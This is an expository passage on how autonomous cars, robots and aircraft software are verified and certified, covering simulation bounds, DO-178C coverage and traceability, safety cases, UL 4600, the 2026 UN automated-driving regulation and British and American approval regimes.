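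The arithmetic for miles also applies to simulated runs. If n random scenarios in a row produce no violation, we can be 99 percent confident that at most about 4.6/n of all scenarios would cause one. About 460 passes in a row therefore give a limit of 1 percent. Curcio and colleagues' 2026 method guarantees the same limit for robot policies but requires more than twice as many passes. For road deaths, the limit must be far lower than 1 percent. Showing that at most one in 100 million scenarios would cause a violation would take about 460 million passes in a row.

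All these bounds apply to the simulated machine. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot stayed close enough to its path in all 4,000 simulated runs, which puts the chance of a violation below 0.075 percent per run. The physical robot repeatedly strayed too far from its path with a guard that looked equally far ahead. The two tests injected faults in different ways, and the simulation's equations also left out some of the real robot's physics. More simulated runs would have tightened the bound without accounting for the missing physics.

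The choice of scenarios matters as much as the physics. An older study that Waymo cites reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is some evidence about deaths, which the miles driven so far are too few to provide. But every scenario came from a crash between human drivers, so the test could not reveal dangers that only driverless cars create.

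### What a proof and a mileage record leave uncovered

A proof and a mileage record have different gaps:

| Source of danger | Proof about the software | Mileage record |
|---|---|---|
| A rare combination of events that the model includes | Covered | Probably absent |
| An effect that the model omits, such as wheel slip | Not covered | Covered if it is common |
| A closure that the car does not recognise | Not covered if the proof assumes correct perception | Covered only if somebody counts such incidents |
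| A new software release | Covered once engineers repeat the proof | Not covered until the fleet has driven far enough |
| A new city | Covered if the assumptions hold there | Not covered if conditions differ |

Engineers can combine evidence from driving with the confidence they had in a car beforehand. A researcher quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. No company would put a car on the road without taking precautions first, so the researcher's group asked how much safe driving adds to existing confidence. They concluded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after the driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

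A calculation with Bayes' rule illustrates this. Suppose a car has either a tenth of the human death rate or three times that rate, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. The safe version has a 90 percent chance of such a record, and the dangerous version about 4 percent. The record lowers the engineers' estimate of the chance that the car is dangerous to 4 percent if they started at 50 percent, and to 0.5 percent if they started at 10 percent.

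A proof can justify higher initial confidence in a system's safety, but only if it rules out a likely cause of danger. Proving that a car's braking software keeps a safe gap might do this if the software is new and complicated. The same proof would have added little confidence in Waymo's freeway service, because the cars there failed to recognise closed lanes or prioritised other hazards over them.

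## How regulators approve autonomous systems

Before a machine can go on the road or in the air, someone has to decide that the evidence for it, such as a proof or a mileage record, is good enough. The rules for that decision were developed for software whose behaviour engineers had specified in advance, and aviation has some of the strictest rules.

### Tracing every line of aircraft software

Aviation authorities in the US and Europe accept DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for use. It sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and level D software has to meet 26.

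Many of these objectives concern traceability. Developers break each requirement for the aircraft into requirements for the software, and break those down until a programmer can write code from them directly. They then link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also be able to trace the code and tests back to the requirements. If a piece of code serves no requirement, either a requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

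The developers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests have exercised. Suppose the survey boat's software had to meet the same standard, and one of its rules was "turn back if fuel is low, or if the weather is bad and the base is far away". At level C, the tests have to run every statement, and one test in which the boat turns back is enough. At level B, they also have to produce both outcomes of the decision, which takes two tests. At level A, they have to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself:

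| Fuel low | Weather bad | Base far away | Turn back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |

The first two tests differ only in the fuel, the second and third only in the weather, and the last two only in the distance. A rule with 20 independent conditions needs at least 21 such tests, while testing every combination would take 1,048,576. This makes the method practical, but most combinations go untested. The coverage measure also cannot reveal a requirement that the developers forgot, because there is no code for it.

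A supplement called DO-333, also from 2011, lets developers use formal proof in place of some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, and developers must justify every assumption. They must still run some tests on the real hardware. Airbus used proof instead of some unit tests for software on the A380.

### Where learned software breaks the chain

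A neural network's program is a short series of multiplications, additions and comparisons, and nearly every input runs all of it, so one or two tests can reach full structural coverage. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would not reduce that coverage.

Traceability also fails, because a reviewer can trace "stop for pedestrians" only to all the network's weights together and can't trace any single weight back to a requirement. The training data is the closest thing to a detailed requirement, but it consists of examples, and a reviewer can't tell from them what the network will do with inputs that fall between them.

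An agent that chooses among prewritten plans poses a milder problem. Developers can trace each plan to a requirement, but tests that trigger every plan once may miss what happens when events arrive in an unusual order. The satellite software that Dennis and colleagues checked had this problem. Under DO-333, a proof that covers every order of events could in principle fill the gap, and such a proof is easier to produce for a small agent. If an agent creates new plans while it operates, developers have no list of plans to trace, so they have to specify what every plan must satisfy and have the software check each plan before acting on it.

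### A safety case for one claim

Regulators can instead let developers choose their own evidence, provided they explain in a safety case why it is sufficient. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (November 2025) describes a robot that patrols a nuclear store. A "safety wrapper" controls the speed commands that reach the robot's wheels, slowing it when radiation passes one threshold and stopping it when radiation passes a higher, critical one.

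| Part of the safety case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot stops whenever the radiation around it is critical |
| Argument | Every speed command goes through the wrapper. After a critical reading, the next command is zero speed. The wheels obey it |
| Evidence | Model checks of the wrapper, braking tests, calibration records for the sensor |
| Assumption most open to doubt | Critical radiation always produces a critical reading |

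The paper describes the model checks, but a full case would also need the other two kinds of evidence. The first check tests whether the wrapper ever follows a radiation reading with the wrong speed command. A wrapper that froze after a critical reading would pass this check because it would never send a wrong command. A second check, on a model with 209 states, shows that the wrapper never gets stuck. Together, the checks support the argument that the wrapper's next command after a critical reading is zero speed, though the first check sets no time limit.

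The assumption about the sensor is harder to defend. Some Geiger counters read much too low, or even zero, in very intense radiation. A robot with such a counter could patrol at full speed through the most dangerous part of the store, even though every proof about the wrapper was correct.

The researchers also wrote a program that keeps the safety case up to date. Whenever an engineer saves a change to the list of properties, the program reruns the model checker PRISM and rebuilds the argument, with one claim for each property and the formula and result attached. This prevents copying errors, but it does not check that the formula matches the claim. One claim in the paper is that critical radiation always triggers emergency mode. Its formula is

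P>=1 [F (rad=2 & sw=2)]

where rad=2 means critical radiation and sw=2 means emergency mode. The formula requires only that the robot is certain to be in both conditions at once at some point. A robot that ignored two critical readings and reacted to the third could satisfy it, whereas a perfect robot that might finish its patrol without meeting critical radiation would not. A closer translation is

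P>=1 [G (rad=2 => F sw=2)]

which means that critical radiation is always followed, sooner or later, by emergency mode. A reviewer has to notice the difference, because the program would attach either formula to the same sentence.

Manufacturers usually write their own safety cases, and they want their systems approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers involved, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A useful reviewer therefore begins with the most questionable assumption in the safety case.

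UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, lists many hazards and topics that a safety case must either address or give a reason for leaving out. It calls for an independent assessment and requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show when a claim has stopped being true. For the claim "the car recognises closed lanes", an indicator could be the number of times a car enters one. Waymo's closed-lane incidents would have counted against that claim even though nobody was hurt. UL 4600 does not prescribe a verification method or set an acceptable level of risk, and companies follow it voluntarily unless a regulator or customer requires it.

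### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN has taken a similar approach to cars. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026. The rules take legal effect in two ways because countries belong to two agreements.

Under a 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea, the rules bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the agreement's 62 members took part in the June vote, which was unanimous. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave members six months to object to the regulation, provisionally Regulation No. 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless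 more than a fifth of members (at least 13) object.

The same rules are only a template for countries in a 1998 agreement, which include the US, China and Canada. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal summary of the drafts from May, describes what a manufacturer has to do:

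- Run a safety management system, meaning an organised process for finding and controlling risks, which the authorities can audit.
- Submit a safety case showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- Support it with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, in scenarios that cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.
- Monitor the vehicles in service and report significant safety events.

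A competent and careful driver is a stricter standard than human drivers in general, the comparison used in Waymo's published figures. The rules leave open how a manufacturer should apply this standard. A proposed passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers use different approaches or combine them, without presuming that any one is better than the others.

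NHTSA's list of the draft's main provisions includes the safety case, testing and monitoring, but not formal proof or any limit on a controller's complexity. A manufacturer could still use a proof as evidence. Covering "reasonably foreseeable conditions" is a narrower target than covering every behaviour, which the first premise of the argument for simplification requires. The manufacturer's own analysis largely determines which conditions count as reasonably foreseeable.

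The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (available on EUR-Lex) requires manufacturers to supply safety documentation as well as pass tests, citing the complexity of automated driving as the reason. It does not require them to use simpler controllers.

### American self-certification and the British Act

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without prior approval from NHTSA. The agency can later investigate vehicles and order a recall. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving was in force, according to a summary by Inside Global Tech. States have their own powers over driving, and California used them to bar Waymo's cars from its freeways.

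NHTSA wrote many of its standards for vehicles with a driver. In a research project, it examined 81 of them to see how they could apply to unconventional designs. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency asked which standards had become "vestigial", meaning they impose costs but may no longer make anyone safer.

A vehicle that cannot meet a standard needs an exemption. In July 2026 NHTSA approved vehicles without manual controls from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Exemptions are one of the few cases in which the agency reviews a driverless vehicle in advance, and it can attach conditions, such as regular reports. Its other main tool is the inquiry, which it can open when it doubts a manufacturer's certification or suspects a defect. Federal officials have opened one into Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater designed without a steering wheel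 or pedals. The safety of the vehicles could affect the outcome of both cases, but neither depends on whether a planner is small enough to verify.

The UK chose to approve self-driving vehicles in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for its driving. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

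The requirement to drive legally could give British manufacturers a reason to use formal methods. Some traffic rules, such as speed limits and the order of priority at a junction, are precise enough to state in temporal logic. A company could prove that its planner obeys these rules as long as the vehicle perceives the road correctly, though the Act does not require such a proof.

### Machine learning in aircraft

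Aviation authorities are trying to extend their detailed process to learned software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed the idea of "learning assurance", in which developers trace requirements to the data as well as the code. They must show that the training data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, that the training process was sound, and that the finished network still behaves as intended on the aircraft's computer. EASA began a public consultation on detailed requirements in November 2025. The American standards body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe.

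Both efforts start with networks that stop learning before they enter service. This restriction is a simplification, because the network that flies is the one the authority approved. EASA also studied formal methods with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, using a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. They treated proof as one possible source of evidence. A proof could show, for example, that a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the estimate.

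Aircraft developers get more direct credit for a simple guard. SAE's general guidelines for aircraft systems let one component meet level A and another only level C, rather than both meeting level A, if the two are independent and both would have to fail to cause a catastrophe. A small guard at level A can therefore lower the standard for the complicated controller it protects. ASTM's standard F3269 describes how to build such a guard for an aircraft whose main software is too complex for the usual methods.

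None of these rules requires either a formal proof or a simple controller, but they differ in how much credit they give:

| Rules | Formal proof | Simple controller |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-333 | Rewarded, since it can replace some reviews and tests | Rewarded indirectly, since there is less to trace and test |
| UL 4600 | Accepted as evidence | No specific credit |
| UN regulation | Can support the safety case | No specific credit |
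| US vehicle standards | Ignored | Ignored |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Not mentioned, but could help to show legal driving | Ignored |
| European and SAE work on learned aircraft software | One possible source of evidence | Rewarded if it is an independent guard |

### How many systems go through certification

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24 percent of respondents said their system had gone through a certification process. Only 41 people answered that question, so this is about ten systems. Even if the 41 had been a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from 14 to 39 percent. They were volunteers, and some may have worked on model-based software without any autonomy.

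The answers also predate the paper, as the researchers collected them between April and June 2019. Of all respondents, 40 percent worked in the space industry and 9 percent in the car industry. The certification standards they named were NASA's, a set of security guidelines and companies' internal rules, so "certified" did not necessarily mean that a public authority had approved the machine.

At the time of the survey, only 12 percent of the autonomous components used machine learning, while 35 percent used explicit rules. Automated analysis of models, the category closest to model checking, made up just 3 percent of the methods respondents reported using to check these components. Most developers in the survey thus had the kind of software best suited to formal verification but did not formally verify it. The complexity of learned controllers can't be the only reason formal methods are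 rare.

### Certifying a machine in layers

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, start from the way society licenses people. A pilot has to be able to fly the aircraft, know the rules and show good judgement when the rules run out. They propose dividing an autonomous system into three corresponding layers and certifying each in its own way:

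- The reactions layer handles immediate control, such as holding a course. Engineers can certify it with established methods.
- The rules layer follows specific written rules, such as which boat gives way. Formal verification can show that the system obeys them.
- The principles layer deals with situations that the rules do not cover or in which they conflict. It uses general priorities, such as putting people's safety before property.

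Suppose the survey boat is not allowed to enter a nature reserve, but a swimmer is in trouble inside it. The rules layer would keep the boat out, and the principles layer could let it in. Engineers can prove that the boat applies its priorities in the stated order, but regulators or the public have to decide what that order should be.

The framework suits systems with explicit decision-making, like the Gwendolen agents. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no separate layers to certify, so requiring the layers would mean requiring a certain architecture. The requirement would also have done little about the closures that Waymo's cars failed to recognise.

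### Rules that a regulator can check from outside

Regulators may have to judge software that a company will not or cannot open to inspection. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) propose that regulators write safety rules in temporal logic and check them against recordings of what the machine does. Each recording gets a score as well as a pass or fail. For the rule "speed always stays below 90", the score is 90 minus the highest speed, so a run that peaks at 84 scores 6 and one that peaks at 102 scores −12. The regulator looks at the share of passes, the average score and the worst score, then tells the designers which behaviour to improve.

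The researchers tried this on a learned driver in the video game *Mario Kart* and on TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in simulation. They tested each policy, adjusted its training rewards based on the results, retrained it and tested it again.

| Rule | Passes before | Passes after | Worst score before | Worst score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game: keep to the speed limit | 30% | 83% | −12 | −10 |
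| Game: return to the track in time | 8% | 99% | −19 | −19 |
| Game: wait to accelerate after a sharp turn | 87% | 95% | −2.14 | −2.14 |
| Robot: no long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal in time | 18% | 54% | −1.66 | −0.88 |
| Robot: do not linger near obstacles | 45% | 67% | −0.23 | −0.22 |

The average gain in these figures is 39.5 percentage points. The paper states 43.8, apparently because it counts the robot's 27-point gain on sharp turns as 53. Pass rates rose for all six rules, but for three of them the worst violation was as bad as before. A regulator who cares about rare disasters would learn more from the last two columns than from the first two.

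Sakano and colleagues do not try to make the recordings cover every situation or to search for rare failures. One of 100 runs failed, so the true failure rate for returning to the track could be nearly 5 percent, and this result covers only one track in a game. They also drove a real TurtleBot3 with both policies. The retrained policy took the smoother path but turned more often than it had in simulation.

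The rules can have gaps. The rule against long, sharp turns allows the robot to turn sharply for up to 50 time steps, as long as it then turns gently for about five. A robot could repeat this pattern indefinitely, turning sharply almost 90 percent of the time, and still pass. Designers who train a policy to score well on published rules may produce such behaviour unintentionally, so a regulator would be wise to leave some tests unpublished.

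This method works with any controller, and the regulator can understand the rules without understanding the network. But because it samples behaviour, it provides the same kind of evidence as a road test. Its main advantage over counting crashes is that it can detect dangerous driving that didn't cause a crash.

### Approval after an update

Regulators approve a machine as it is at one moment, but its software changes every few weeks. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires carmakers to have a system for managing updates and to determine whether each update affects an existing approval. If it does, the approval authority must review the vehicle again.

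After a change, it is hard to know which parts of a safety case to recheck. *Towards Continuous Assurance* cites a survey which found that people still maintain safety cases mostly by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors, and tend to overestimate how much of a case a change affects. The paper proposes linking each claim to its evidence and to an estimate of the cost of producing that evidence again. After a change, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and begin with those that matter most for safety. The researchers have not yet built this part.

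If the inspection robot gets a larger, heavier battery, the claim that the wrapper orders a stop after a critical reading remains valid, because the wrapper has not changed. The claim about the robot's range on a full charge needs new evidence. The claim that it stops within a certain distance is uncertain, because a heavier robot may brake more slowly.

Sorting claims like this saves little work when the network is retrained. Training can alter every weight, so every claim that depends on the network becomes uncertain. A Simplex-style guard helps because its proof does not depend on any assumption about the controller it monitors. If the guard, the hardware and the conditions of use stay the same, the developers can replace the network without repeating the proof.

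### Whether rules should demand simpler controllers

One reason for such a rule is that assessors can follow an argument about a wrapper with 209 states, but have to take much of an argument about a large network on trust. Another is that developers may choose more complexity than is good for everyone else, because companies have commercial reasons to add features and people outside the company bear part of the risk. There is some precedent in nuclear safety. According to *Towards Continuous Assurance*, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US have jointly called for designs that separate AI from other parts of a system, partly to contain faults and make the safety argument easier to trace.

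A legal limit on a controller's complexity would need a way to measure it, and none of the usual measures reliably predicts how hard a controller is to verify. If the law limited the number of lines of code, a developer could move the complexity into a neural network's weights. If it limited the number of weights in the controller, the developer could move them into the perception software. The controller would then comply with the law, but the safety case would depend even more on assumptions about what the car can detect.

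A strict limit could also lead to more deaths. Waymo's cars rely on large learned components and have injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers. A rule that excluded such cars because nobody can verify them completely would have put more people in human-driven ones. A simpler planner would also have left the hardest problem unsolved, which is that nobody has a formal specification for recognising a pedestrian or a closed lane.

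Regulators could avoid most of these objections with a narrower rule that leaves the main controller alone and requires a small, independent safety function wherever a simple action is reliably safe. They could then ask for a proof of that function and a list of everything the proof assumes. Aviation's assurance levels already encourage this but don't require it. The same rule would be much harder to write for freeways, because stopping there can be dangerous.
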